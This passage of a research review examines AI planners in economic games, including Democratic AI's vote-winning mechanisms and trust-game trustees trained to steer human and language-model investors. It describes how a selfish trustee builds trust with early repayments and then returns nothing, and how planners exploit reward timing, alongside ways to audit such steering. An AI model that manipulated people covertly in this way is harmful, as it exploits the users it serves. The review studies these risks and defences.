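### Training a planner to win votes

The team collected about 4,000 records of people playing pilot versions of the game and trained neural networks to imitate them. These virtual players predicted how much a person would contribute next. In the pilots, people's votes had depended most on their payouts from the fund relative to their endowments. The team therefore added up payout divided by endowment over ten rounds and predicted votes with the formula

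chance of voting for A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4 × (a − b)))

where a and b are the player's totals under the two mechanisms.

Under this formula, one extra coin sways some players' votes more than others. If a player is equally likely to vote either way, the coin raises the chance of winning that vote to 67% for a tail player with an endowment of 2, but only to 53% for the head player. There are also three tail players and only one head player. The planner therefore had a strong incentive to favour the tail players, although its reward had no term for equality.

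The planner played simulated games and adjusted its rule to win more predicted votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had beaten other hand-written rules in a tournament played by the virtual players. The team then tested the learned rule on new people. Each group played ten rounds under each of two mechanisms, and each player voted for the one they wanted to play again. The team used data from these tests to improve the virtual players and repeated the cycle.

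Some of the players' protection came from the set-up rather than the reward. The planner had to pay out the whole fund every round and could not redistribute the coins that players kept. It had no memory, so it could not build a profile of anyone, and it ignored the order in which players were listed. But it received their endowments as input, so it could still single out the head player. The voting procedure also gave people a reason to vote honestly. A mechanism's chance of running in the final four rounds equalled its share of the group's votes, so voting for the mechanism they preferred always made it more likely to run.

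### What people voted for

The learned mechanism won more votes than all three hand-written rules. The last two columns of this table use Koster and colleagues' vote counts for each type of player and cover only games with unequal endowments.

| Rival rule | Share of all votes for the learned mechanism | Tail players | Head players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% | 72% | 44% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% | 77% | 22% |
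| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% | 50% | 56% |

The learned mechanism broadly followed the liberal egalitarian rule, since it paid players according to the fraction of their endowment they contributed. But it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half. This protected participants from one another, because players could no longer contribute little and still benefit from what others put in. The reward had no term for free riding, and the mechanism learned to penalize it because doing so won votes.

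Most head players preferred the libertarian rule, which would have let them keep their advantage. This shows that a planner can win an election comfortably while most members of a minority vote against it. Their opposition alone does not make the learned mechanism exploitative, since the head players were rich by luck and the mechanism was openly redistributive.

The learned mechanism's lead over the liberal egalitarian rule depended heavily on the endowments. The mechanism won its largest share of votes, 64.5%, when all players received 10 coins, where the liberal egalitarian and libertarian rules are identical. It won 54.5% when tail players received 6 or 8 coins, and had no reliable lead in the two most unequal conditions, where they received 2 or 4. Its share in those two conditions was 47.4% according to the paper's text, but 48.8% according to the counts in the paper's chart. With tail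 endowments of 2, only 41% of tail players voted for the mechanism, compared with 61% of head players, so the poorer players tended to prefer the liberal egalitarian rule, which was harder on the rich player.

The team also tested whether people could do better than the planner. They trained 61 former players for up to an hour as referees, who divided the fund by hand and earned £2 for every vote they won. With endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, the published text reports that 62.4% of players preferred the planner. The preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, gives 63.3%, and the published chart shows 138 of 219 votes, or 63.0%. The referees were less willing to give the head player a low payout, and they rewarded tail players too little for contributing a large share of their small endowments. However, the referees had practised on only three full simulated games, while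 the planner had trained on about ten million. The result shows that the planner was better at winning votes than briefly trained people, but not that it was fairer to everyone.

None of these elections tested whether a determined player could game the mechanism. Players had to learn how it worked by playing ten rounds, and had little time to look for loopholes. Tacchetti and colleagues, several of whom also worked on this mechanism, warn that a trained participant might disrupt a learned mechanism, and their warning applies here too.

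### The same objective with different simulated players

The second planner used the same kind of network and the same objective, and its simulated players voted by the same formula, which the team had derived from human data. Only the model of the players' contributions differed. The simulation gave each player a random starting level of generosity and exact knowledge of how the mechanism worked. After each round, each player adjusted its contribution in whichever direction would raise its own earnings if the other players' contributions stayed the same. The team called the result the rational mechanism.

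When endowments were unequal, the rational mechanism neglected the head player and paid out mainly to the tail players. Real head players soon stopped contributing. The public fund shrank, and groups earned significantly less in total than under the mechanism trained on models of people. Koster and colleagues conclude that this harmed everyone, including the tail players. Overall, 57.2% of 736 voters preferred the mechanism trained on models of people.

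The votes by type of player complicate this picture:

| Tail endowment | Tail players preferring the human-trained mechanism | Head players preferring it | All players preferring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 70% | 55% |
| 4 | 46% | 67% | 51% |
| 6 | 61% | 83% | 67% |
| 8 | 65% | 63% | 64% |
| 10 | 48% | 49% | 48% |

In the two most unequal conditions, tail players split their votes almost evenly between the two mechanisms. Most of the human-trained mechanism's narrow lead there came from the head players. So even if a planner could have trained on these real votes, they would have given it only a weak signal that neglecting the head player was a mistake. The signal was much clearer when tail players received 6 or 8 coins.

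The paper does not establish why training on simulated players misled the planner, but the way those players learned suggests one possibility. They responded to whether the next coin would pay off, and never compared their earnings with what they would have had by contributing nothing. Suppose a rule pays the head player nothing for the first five coins and 1.1 coins for each one after that. A simulated player that starts by contributing six coins makes a small profit on each further coin, so it works its way up to ten and ends the round with 5.5 coins. A person can see that keeping all ten would have been better. A planner trained only on the simulated player could learn to expect the head player to keep contributing under such a rule.

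The comparison shows that an objective does not by itself determine how a planner treats people. Both planners were trained to win votes, which they predicted with the same formula, but they treated the head player very differently because they had learned from different models of behaviour. Designers who inspected only the reward could not have told the two apart. When all endowments were equal, the two mechanisms did about equally well, so the participant model mattered most where favouring one group over another could gain votes.

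The human-trained planner also had no direct incentive to treat the head player well, since the head player had only one of the four votes. But without the head player's coins, there was less to distribute to the tail players. The head player's main protection was therefore the freedom to stop contributing, and a realistic participant model helped because it exposed the planner to this response during training. Compulsory contributions would remove that protection. If the endowments were 10, 4, 4 and 4 and everyone had to contribute everything, the fund would hold 35.2 coins. A planner that gave the head player nothing could pay each tail player 11.7 coins, compared with 8.8 from an equal split.

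Koster and colleagues say that human data "may be crucial" for designing mechanisms with AI. *The Good Shepherd*, which used a similar game, suggests that this depends on the objective. Its planner was trained to maximise the players' total earnings, using only simulated learners that pursued their own earnings. In tests with 236 groups of people, total earnings were still higher under this planner than under four simpler rules, although the analysis excluded 39% of responses because players had dropped out. Total earnings depend only on contributions, so moving a coin from the head player to a tail player does not raise this planner's reward. The same transfer can raise the reward of a planner trained to win votes, so a false assumption that the head player will tolerate it can inflate that planner's reward more. The two projects also differed in other ways, so this explanation is plausible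 but untested.

In *HCMD-zero*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) collected new human data for each version of the mechanism so that the data would not go out of date. Groups played the same version twice and voted for the run they preferred. The two runs differed only because people's choices did, but the planner could learn from those differences. It then trained against copies of itself to win more votes. After seven cycles, 1,656 participants and about $40,000, the method produced a mechanism that new players preferred to a strong hand-designed rival. Collecting new data makes the participant model more accurate, but the planner still has the same incentive to favour a majority.

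### Can the objective protect a minority?

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that Democratic AI could suffer from the "tyranny of the majority", in which a majority uses its votes against a minority. They consider the problem less acute in their game because the minority there is the rich player, and in real societies the disadvantaged usually outnumber the advantaged. For other uses, they suggest changing the cost function that the planner is trained to optimise, "much as protections for minorities are often enshrined in law". The preprint mentions "hard or soft constraints" but recommends neither.

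Their defence of the game is reasonable but limited, because in all the elections they reported with unequal endowments, the minority was the richest player. They did not test three rich players and one poor one, where favouring the rich could win three votes under the same objective. Honest voting would not solve the problem either. The procedure that chose the mechanism for the last four rounds is equivalent to drawing one player's ballot at random. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies a broader class of such rules, under which nobody gains by misreporting. These rules do worst when a small group has a very strong preference and nearly everyone else has a weak preference the other way, because they then follow the majority and do outsized harm to the minority.

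A soft constraint is a penalty in the reward, so the planner can still break the constraint if doing so wins enough votes to outweigh the penalty. Suppose a harsher rule leaves one rich player 5 coins below an agreed minimum but wins one more vote among three poorer players. A penalty of more than 0.2 votes per missing coin would prevent this. If there are 30 poorer players and the harsher rule wins ten more votes, the penalty has to exceed 2 votes per coin to protect the rich player from the same loss. Designers would have to recalculate the penalty whenever the size of the majority changed.

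A hard constraint avoids this problem, but its reliability depends on what it restricts. If designers require that the head player earn at least 10 coins in simulation, the guarantee depends on how closely the simulated players match real ones, and the rational mechanism shows how badly simulated players can predict real behaviour. Restricting the rule itself is safer. For example, designers could require the mechanism to repay every contribution in full before it divides the remaining money. Nobody could then lose by contributing, however they or the others behaved. With endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4 and full contributions, this would leave 13.2 coins to share. If the tail players received all of that, they would have 8.4 coins each and the head player would have 10.

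The majority would lose little under such a rule. The liberal egalitarian rule gives each tail player 8.8 coins if the head player contributes everything, but only 6.4 if the head player keeps its coins. The head player would only break even by contributing, so the planner might still need to give it a small share of the surplus as encouragement. Nobody has tested such a rule on players, but it shows that a planner can seek votes within a limit that the votes cannot override.

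The comparison with law also suggests hard limits on what a majority can decide. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) discusses principles that the AI company Anthropic developed with members of the public, in a process that kept statements a majority supported and left minority views aside. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that judges should give less weight to the majority's wishes when minority rights are at stake. Such a right restricts the majority's choices, whereas an extra term in a cost function is only weighed against the majority's votes.

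Another option is to change how votes are combined. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) examines the Habermas machine, an AI system for helping divided groups find common ground. The machine's voting rule readily overrides a minority to satisfy even a slight majority. In experiments, minority opinions influenced the winning statements, but only on average. The paper proposes a rule that guarantees minority groups some influence and lets them avoid the statements they dislike most. This would be a useful addition to Democratic AI, but designers would still have to decide how large a group must be to qualify, and in a game with one head player and three tail players, the minority is a single person.

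### A planner for a shared pool

A later project rewarded the planner for total earnings instead of votes, and used a game in which the planner could exclude players. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) gave a planner control of a common pool of 200 coins. Each round, the planner offered coins from the pool to four players, who chose how many to keep and how many to return. Returned coins grew by 40%, but the pool could not hold more than 200, and the game ended if the pool ran out. The planner's reward was the total number of coins the players kept over 40 rounds.

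If everyone keeps about 29% of what they receive, the pool can last indefinitely, and a full pool yields about 57 coins a round. One person can earn more by keeping a larger share, as long as the others hold back. The planner's reward is the same whether one player keeps all 57 coins or four players keep about 14 each, so the objective doesn't directly discourage the planner from excluding people.

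The team tested the learned planner and three hand-written rules on 40 groups each. Equal offers encouraged free riding, and only 5% of those games reached round 40. Proportional offers based each player's share on how much they had returned in the previous round. These games reached the end 60% of the time, but never with all four players still active. A mixture of the two rules kept everyone active in 30% of games, and the pool collapsed in the rest.

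The learned planner produced about 150% more earnings than the proportional rule, the highest-earning of the three. Inequality was also lower, with a Gini index just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4 under the proportional rule. Sixty-five percent of the planner's games reached round 40, and all four players were still active in 55% of those.

The planner usually excluded low contributors for only about one to five rounds, then made them a larger offer to bring them back. Under the harsher proportional rule, a player who returned nothing received nothing in the next round, and so had nothing to return and stayed out for good. This could happen even to players who had not chosen to free ride, because players could return only whole coins. Anyone offered less than one coin had to keep it, and the rule then treated them as if they had refused to contribute.

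The learned planner was strict when the pool was low and offered coins more equally when the pool was large. Once the pool is full, further growth is wasted, so the planner gives up little by sharing with people who return less. Letting them back in also brought the group's average rate of return closer to the best level. Equality therefore helped raise total earnings in this game, but if permanent exclusion had raised them further, the planner would have been rewarded for that instead.

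The virtual players in this project closely predicted real groups' results, even under a rule absent from their training data. Models this accurate could also help a planner with a different goal steer people against their interests. The team used them to find a simple rule that imitated the learned planner. The rule offered coins almost entirely in proportion to past returns until the pool was nearly full, then shifted towards equal offers. Real players earned about as much under this rule as under the learned planner, and their earnings were more equal. Under a planner that was later retrained, players earned more in total than under the simple rule, but their earnings were again less equal.

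Players rated the simple rule as fairer and easier to understand than the learned planners, and they were more willing to play under it again. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the researchers explained how the simple rule worked but told players only the learned planner's goal. Still, the ratings are a reason not to treat total earnings as a full measure of what participants want. In the last experiment, groups played three games in a row, and their earnings rose from the first game to the third under the retrained planner but fell under the proportional rule. Experience therefore did not lead players to undermine the planner, at least over three games and when they were not told how it made its decisions.

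## A trust game: the same training method with a selfish and a fair objective

Democratic AI's two planners had the same objective but different simulated players. An experiment with a ten-round trust game instead kept the simulated players the same and changed the objective. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan trained one planner to earn as much as possible for itself and another to finish the game with equal earnings for both sides. The paper calls both planners adversaries because the method was built to find weaknesses in human choice.

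### Learning to steer people's choices

As in Democratic AI, the team trains the planner on a neural network fitted to records of people's choices, then runs the planner on new people. The network is recurrent, so it keeps a running summary of past events, and it stays fixed while the planner trains. The planner controls what the simulated person experiences, such as when a reward arrives, and earns points when the simulated person does what the designers want. When real people play, the network only updates its summary based on their choices and passes it to the planner, which uses it to pick the next reward.

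The team first tried this on a task from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). People choose 100 times between two squares and learn after each choice whether it earned a cent. The planner has to place exactly 25 rewards on each square, so neither is better overall, but 157 new people chose the planner's target square 70% of the time rather than the 50% that equal rewards would suggest. The planner put rewards on the target square when people were likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when people were unlikely to choose that square.

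The equal allocation was a hard constraint, and the planner satisfied it in every game. But the constraint covered only the number of rewards, so the planner could still steer people through their timing. Timing also gave the planner influence in a second task, in which people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The planner raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 by changing when the rare shapes appeared, but not how many there were.

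A hand-written algorithm can also steer people in this way. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the one that won Dan and Loewenstein's competition. It rewarded the target option in a regular pattern and broke off the pattern whenever a participant tried the other option. Participants chose the target 69.8% of the time, and doing so cost many of them money. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average, compared with 24.6 for the rest.

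The learned method's advantage is that it finds such tactics without a psychologist's insight, for whatever target the designers set. But it needs a good model of the participants. A planner trained against a standard learning algorithm got only 58% target choices when the team ran it against their model of people, compared with 76% for the planner trained on that model.

### Ten rounds with a trained trustee

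In the trust game, an investor receives 20 units at the start of each round and sends any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much of the tripled sum to return. In each round,

investor's earnings = 20 − sent + returned

trustee's earnings = 3 × sent − returned

The two payoffs add up to 20 + 2 × sent, so the total depends only on the investor's choice, and the trustee only decides how to divide it. The investor gains by investing if the trustee returns more than a third of the tripled sum. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that people in trust games invest about half of what they have, and trustees return about 37% of the gains. At those rates, an investor who sends 10 units in this game gets back about 11.

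Dezfouli and colleagues had people play the investor and the planner play the trustee. The planner could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled sum. To build the simulated investor, the team recorded 232 people playing with a trustee that picked one of these options at random. People generally invested more after a high repayment. According to the paper's supplementary information, a network with only three internal units was enough to model their behaviour.

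The team then trained two trustees against this simulated investor, with different rewards:

- **MAX** received its own earnings, 3 × sent − returned, after every round.
- **FAIR** received nothing until the last round, and then minus the absolute difference between the two players' total earnings.

MAX and FAIR were trained the same way except for the reward, so comparing them is an unusually clean test of what changing a reward can do. The team ran MAX on 209 new people and FAIR on 155. MAX earned significantly more than FAIR, and FAIR left a significantly smaller gap between the players. Each also beat the random trustee on its own measure, though this was easy for MAX because the random trustee returns half of the tripled sum on average.

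MAX began with high repayments, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. When an investor sent only about a fifth of their units early in the game, MAX returned up to 75% of the tripled sum. For example, an investor who sent 4 of their 20 units would get 9 back and finish the round with 25. If this persuaded the investor to send 16 units in a later round and MAX then returned nothing, the investor would have 29 units over the two rounds, 11 fewer than by keeping everything, and MAX would have 51.

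FAIR returned more overall, and its investors sent more as the game went on. But it also influenced them by making large repayments in the early rounds when investments were small. Later, its repayments became proportional to what the investor sent. FAIR was raising investments so that it could balance the totals by the end. Dezfouli and colleagues point out that its strategy would have been the same throughout if it had been balancing each round separately. Both trustees therefore steered investors, but changing the reward changed who gained from it.

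### Why equal earnings are not enough

The FAIR reward measures only the gap between the players, so it treats a poor equal outcome and a rich one alike. Suppose the investor sends the same amount in every round and the trustee divides the total equally:

| Sent | Tripled sum | Returned | Each player earns | Investor's gain over keeping all 20 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 15 | −5 | 0 |
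| 10 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 60 | 30 | 30 | +10 | 0 |

All three cases get the best possible FAIR score, zero. With the five repayment options, the trustee could match the middle row only approximately, by mixing repayments of 25% and 50%, but could match the other two exactly. Over ten rounds, each player would earn 150 units in one of those two cases and 300 in the other. In the poorer case, the trustee keeps everything the investor sends, and the investor ends up with 50 units fewer than by refusing to invest.

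The real FAIR trustee did better than its reward required. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which reused the human data, describes the result as a win for both sides, with high earnings and a small gap. The reward gave the trustee two indirect reasons to encourage investment. First, if the investor sends fewer than 5 units, a gap is unavoidable in that round. An investor who sends 2, for example, has 18 left, and the trustee has 6 even if it returns nothing. Second, larger investments make it easier to correct a gap. The trustee can shift the difference in earnings by 30 units when the investor sends 5, and by 120 when the investor sends 20, by choosing between returning nothing and returning everything. Neither reason has anything to do with making the investor richer, and in a game with different numbers they might not have encouraged investment.

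A better reward would solve this part of the problem. The AI Economist's product of equality and total income is 30, 40 and 60 per round in the three cases, and the worse-off player earns 15, 20 and 30. Rewarding either measure would favour full investment.

But these measures would still not reflect how the trustee reached the final totals. Suppose an investor sends 4 units in an early round and gets half of the tripled sum back, leaving the investor with 22 and the trustee with 6. In a later round the investor sends 9 units and gets nothing back, leaving the investor with 11 and the trustee with 27. Each player has 33 units from the two rounds, so the gap is zero. The investor might reasonably object to the second of these rounds, but a reward based on totals would not reflect that. This example is invented, though the FAIR trustee's repayments to people did fall from the third round onwards.

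Requiring the trustee to return at least half of the tripled sum would deal with this more directly, because nobody could then lose by investing. It would also fix the FAIR reward. When the trustee returns exactly half, the investor finishes the round ahead by 20 minus the amount sent, and higher repayments widen that lead. The gap over the whole game could then be zero only if the investor sent all 20 units every round, so the only perfect score would be the outcome in which both earn the most. The trustee could still use generous repayments to encourage investment, but it couldn't recover the cost later by returning less than half. Dezfouli and colleagues did not try this constraint.

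### When influence becomes exploitation

Any trustee influences later investments through what it returns, and people in the experiment responded even to random repayments, so influence alone cannot be the objection to these trustees. A shop that gives returning customers a discount also changes their behaviour, and few people would call that exploitation.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses four features that might distinguish manipulation from acceptable influence. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward during training. It has intent if it behaves as though it were planning towards an objective, whether or not it has a mind. Its influence is covert to the extent that people are unaware of it, and harmful if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it.

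MAX and FAIR are alike on incentive and intent. Each was trained on the investor's responses over ten rounds, and each learned to accept a worse result early for a better one later. Carroll and colleagues note that long horizons give a system more opportunities for manipulation, and ten rounds were evidently long enough. Both trustees were also partly covert, because the investor saw every repayment but not the network tracking their choices. The investor would also have found it hard to infer either trustee's goal, since both responded to small early investments with large repayments.

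The trustees differ most in how much they harm the investor, although this depends on what the investor's earnings are compared with. The reported tests compare the earnings gap and the trustee's income across conditions. For the investor, a more useful baseline is the 200 units they could have had by never investing. By that measure, an investor who ends with more than 200 under MAX has gained from the game, even if the trustee gained far more, while an investor who ends with 150 under a perfectly equal split has lost.

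Influencing people's choices may be objectionable even when it does not harm them. Carroll and colleagues discuss organ donation, where making people donors unless they opt out greatly increases registrations. Many people consider the result good, but the policy works partly through inertia and arguably bypasses people's own judgment. Similarly, if FAIR raises an investor's earnings by exploiting a predictable reaction to early generosity, the result may be fair and the means still unacceptable.

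One way to judge the means of steering is to ask whether they would still work if the investor knew the trustee's policy. An investor who knew that MAX would return nothing in the last round would send nothing in that round, and one who knew that its repayments were about to collapse would stop earlier. MAX therefore depends on the investor expecting repayments that it will not make. A trustee that reliably divided each round's total equally could get more investment by announcing its policy than by hinting at it through early repayments. Once the investor sends at least 5 units, they earn 10 plus the amount sent, so an investor who knew and trusted the rule would send all 20 and earn 30. The announced policy would be an ordinary incentive, much like the shop's discount. The FAIR trustee aimed at equal totals but did not disclose its policy, and the experiment did not compare disclosed and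 undisclosed versions.

Disclosure is a useful but incomplete test for manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, which would cover an undisclosed FAIR as well as MAX. But *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) warns against tying manipulation too closely to secrecy, and gives the example of guilt trips, which can work on people who see what is happening. A trustee could similarly pressure cautious investors by openly reproaching them.

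Investors could in principle exploit the trustee too. MAX paid generously to attract people who invested little, so an investor who understood this could send 4 units, collect 9, and keep sending small amounts while the generous repayments lasted. MAX learned from a model of people who had played with a random trustee, so that model had no examples of investors holding back to get better repayments.

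### Language models in the investor's place

Zhang and colleagues repeated both tasks with four language models as participants. They fitted a separate network to each model's choices and trained new planners against it. The table also includes the human results for comparison. The first two columns of figures come from the task with two equally rewarded options, and the last comes from the trust game.

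| Participant | Target choices without steering | Target choices with steering | MAX trustee's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | about 50% | 70% | 273 |
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% | 377 |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% | less than the investor's |
| Gemini-1.5 | 38% | 94% | 205 (investor: 224) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% | less than the investor's |

Three of the models were much easier to steer than people in the choice task. Once they settled on one option, they rarely tried the other, so the planner could place the other option's rewards where the models would miss them. GPT-3.5 explored more and was harder to steer, but it lost the most in the trust game because it kept investing after low repayments. Resistance to one kind of steering is therefore weak evidence of resistance to another. Newer models have replaced all four, but this is still a reason not to certify a participant as safe after a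 single test.

The two players' totals always add up to 200 plus twice the amount invested. GPT-3.5's trustee earned 377, so GPT-3.5 could have finished above the 200 units it would have had by keeping everything only if it had invested an average of almost 19 of its 20 units per round. Gemini-1.5 and its trustee earned 429 together, so Gemini-1.5 invested about 11.5 units per round on average, and it finished 24 units better off than if it had kept everything. Gemini-1.5 profited even though its trustee was purely selfish, because the trustee had to keep returning units to attract further investment.

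GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 protected themselves by investing very little, and MAX occasionally had to offer high repayments to keep them in the game. The same caution led them to reduce their investments over the rounds with the FAIR trustee, even when it offered moderate repayments, and both sides earned less as a result. A mechanism trained to promote equality cannot produce a good outcome for participants who do not trust it enough to use it.

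The FAIR trustee also treated the models differently from people, although its reward was the same. It was generous to people in the early rounds, but it returned little or nothing to GPT-3.5 at first and made larger repayments later to close the gap. GPT-3.5 invested heavily regardless, so the trustee did not need early repayments to build trust.

### Detecting a manipulative schedule

If the objective does not rule out steering, people could still look for signs of it in participants' behaviour. Dezfouli, who worked at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, said in a news release that the research would help people detect and avoid patterns of choice that others could misuse (CSIRO, 2021).

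In 2026, George, Iyer and colleagues, in *Attractor Inversion*, proposed a way to do this for the choice task and the key-pressing task. They fitted networks with only four internal units to people's choices. These networks are simple enough for researchers to work out where a person's preference would settle if one option repeatedly gave no reward. Under ordinary schedules, the preference settled at −0.24, a slight lean away from the unrewarding option. Under a steering planner, it settled at +1.11, which means that people who had been steered would keep returning to the option after it stopped giving rewards. If these figures are log-odds of choosing that option, as their units suggest, they correspond to choosing it about 44% and 75% of the time.

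An auditor could therefore fit such a network to each user's records and flag anyone whose settling point lies outside the normal range. George and colleagues also found that people's behaviour beforehand predicted how strongly the planner would affect them, with a correlation of −0.60. About 36% of people resisted the steering, and they had almost no preference between the options to begin with. Such predictions could help an auditor warn vulnerable users or help a planner choose its targets.

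The method has not been tried on the trust game, where it would face a harder problem. A change in someone's behaviour is evidence of influence, but MAX and FAIR are both trained to influence investors. To tell them apart, an auditor would also need to know what happened to the investor's earnings and whether the trustee later withdrew the repayments that had encouraged the investment.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* instead studies warning the user during the interaction. It tests an interface that exposes manipulative tactics in conversations with a language model, and measures whether this reduces the shift in the user's beliefs. Such a warning would suit a participant who can still change their mind, like an investor in the third round of ten. Both approaches need access to the interactions, and Carroll and colleagues note that companies rarely let outsiders monitor deployed systems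 when the findings could damage their reputation.

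## Rewards that include other agents' welfare

Many groups of agents have no tax planner or trustee to set terms for everyone. Self-driving cars from rival companies share roads, and trading programs share markets, without a planner that all their operators trust. Researchers have therefore tried to produce cooperation by changing the agents' own rewards, for example by deducting points when an agent gets too far ahead of the others. The risk is that agents without such a reward can easily exploit an agent that has one.

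### Envy and guilt

Inequity aversion is a dislike of unequal outcomes. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for it, to explain why people in laboratory games often give up money for the sake of fairness. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, turned the formula into a reward for learning agents. If N agents earn r₁, r₂ and so on from a game, agent i learns from

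uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where both sums run over the other agents. The α term is a penalty for being behind others, or envy. The β term is a penalty for being ahead of them, or guilt.

Rewards in a multi-step game arrive at different times, so the researchers compared agents' running totals, in which older rewards gradually fade. They got their strongest results with α at 5 and β at 0.05. Even this small guilt weight adds up, because the penalty applies at every step while an agent's lead lasts. If the totals fade by 6% a step, an agent that takes one apple and moves ahead of everyone else gains 1 point from the apple but incurs roughly 0.83 points in guilt penalties over time.

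The team tested these rewards in two games in which five agents collect apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from a river. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. In both games an agent can fine another, which deducts 1 point from the agent and 50 from its target. Ordinary selfish learners did badly in both games.

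Guilt worked well in Cleanup. An agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt by clearing waste, because this produces apples for the others. In groups of five guilty agents, two ended up doing a lot of cleaning. Envy did not help there, since fining a free rider does not make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent among five could keep the apples growing by fining those that took too many.

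The fines destroyed much of what they saved. The formula can reward an envious agent for waste. Suppose it has no apples and the other four agents have 10 each. With α at 5, its reward is −50. If it fines one of the others, its own score drops to −1 and its target's to −40, but its reward rises to about −42 because it now trails only three agents. The group's total score falls from 40 to −11. In a separate two-player test, envious agents pressed a button that took away a richer player's apples, although they gained none themselves.

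### A guilty agent among selfish ones

Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable", because groups cooperated in Cleanup only when almost all their members were guilty agents. A Prisoner's Dilemma can illustrate this kind of exploitation. In this example, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and its partner gets 0. The table shows the value of each of a player's options under four rewards, with the better option in bold. Envy and guilt both have a weight of 0.5.

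| Player's reward | Partner cooperates: cooperate / defect | Partner defects: cooperate / defect |
|---|---|---|
| Own points | 3 / **4** | 0 / **1** |
| Own points minus envy | 3 / **4** | −2 / **1** |
| Own points minus guilt | **3** / 2 | 0 / **1** |
| Both players' points | **6** / 4 | **4** / 2 |

A guilty player cooperates with a cooperator but does better by defecting against a defector. A selfish partner can therefore take advantage of it while it is learning, but then cooperation breaks down and both do poorly. A player rewarded with the total keeps cooperating whatever its partner does, because when it cooperates with a defector, it loses 1 point and the defector gains 3.

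The same thing happened in a larger game. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) put one agent rewarded with the group's total reward into a version of Cleanup with three selfish learners. It did all the cleaning and got no apples, but the group still did much better than four selfish learners would have.

A reward that gives full weight to others' welfare can make an agent extremely easy to exploit. Guilt is safer because it stops when the agent falls behind, but it gives the agent no way to change the behaviour of those ahead of it. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) make this criticism of inequity aversion and similar methods in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, and say these methods work poorly unless the other agents are reliably altruistic too.

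### A planner that anticipates learning

*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) leaves the players selfish and adds a planning agent that can reward or punish them after each move. The planner tries to raise V, the players' total payoff from the game itself. Unlike a tax planner, it does not have to collect the money it hands out, at least in the basic version.

The planner's payments have no direct effect on V. They matter only because they change what the players learn, so the planner has to look ahead. If θᵢ is the number that sets player i's chance of cooperating, the method works like this:

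1. The players move, and the planner gives each of them up to 3 points or takes up to 3 away.
2. The planner calculates how each player will adjust θᵢ in its next learning step. The adjustment, Δθᵢ, is the player's learning rate times the slope of its payoff, including the planner's payments, with respect to θᵢ.
3. The planner estimates the total payoff after those adjustments as V + Σ Δθᵢ × (slope of V with respect to θᵢ).
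4. It changes its payment rule in the direction that raises this estimate, minus a small charge for large payments.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs in the table above, two players without a planner ended up cooperating with each other 0.004% of the time. With the planner, they cooperated 98.7% of the time after 4,000 rounds. When the team switched the planner off and let the players continue for another 4,000 rounds, cooperation fell to 0.48%. The players had adapted to the payments and had no reason to cooperate without them. In Stag Hunt, where nobody gains by being the only one to defect, cooperation lasted after the planner was gone.

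The players' welfare enters this method only through V, so a selfish reward would produce a selfish planner, as in the trust game. In *Deception in Social Learning*, a review of how agents might misuse such powers, Chelărescu (2021) notes that the method assumes a benevolent planner, and considers it an ethical problem if players cannot see the planner's model of them or refuse its payments.

The planner also needs a lot of information. In the main experiments it knew the players' internal settings and how they learned, and Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that agents may want to hide these. Even when agents hide nothing, imprecise information makes the planner less effective. When it estimated payoffs from samples of play rather than calculating them exactly, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell to 61.3% and the average payment per round rose from 0.77 points to 3.31.

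### Agents that learn to pay each other

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, did away with the planner and let every agent pay the others. Each agent has an ordinary policy for playing the game and a separate neural network, its incentive function, which looks at what the others have just done and decides how much to give each of them. Training repeats four steps:

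1. The agents play an episode, and each one's reward is what it earns in the game plus what the others pay it.
2. Each agent updates its policy to earn more of this combined reward.
3. The agents play another episode with their updated policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to raise its own game earnings in the second episode, minus a cost for the payments it made in the first.

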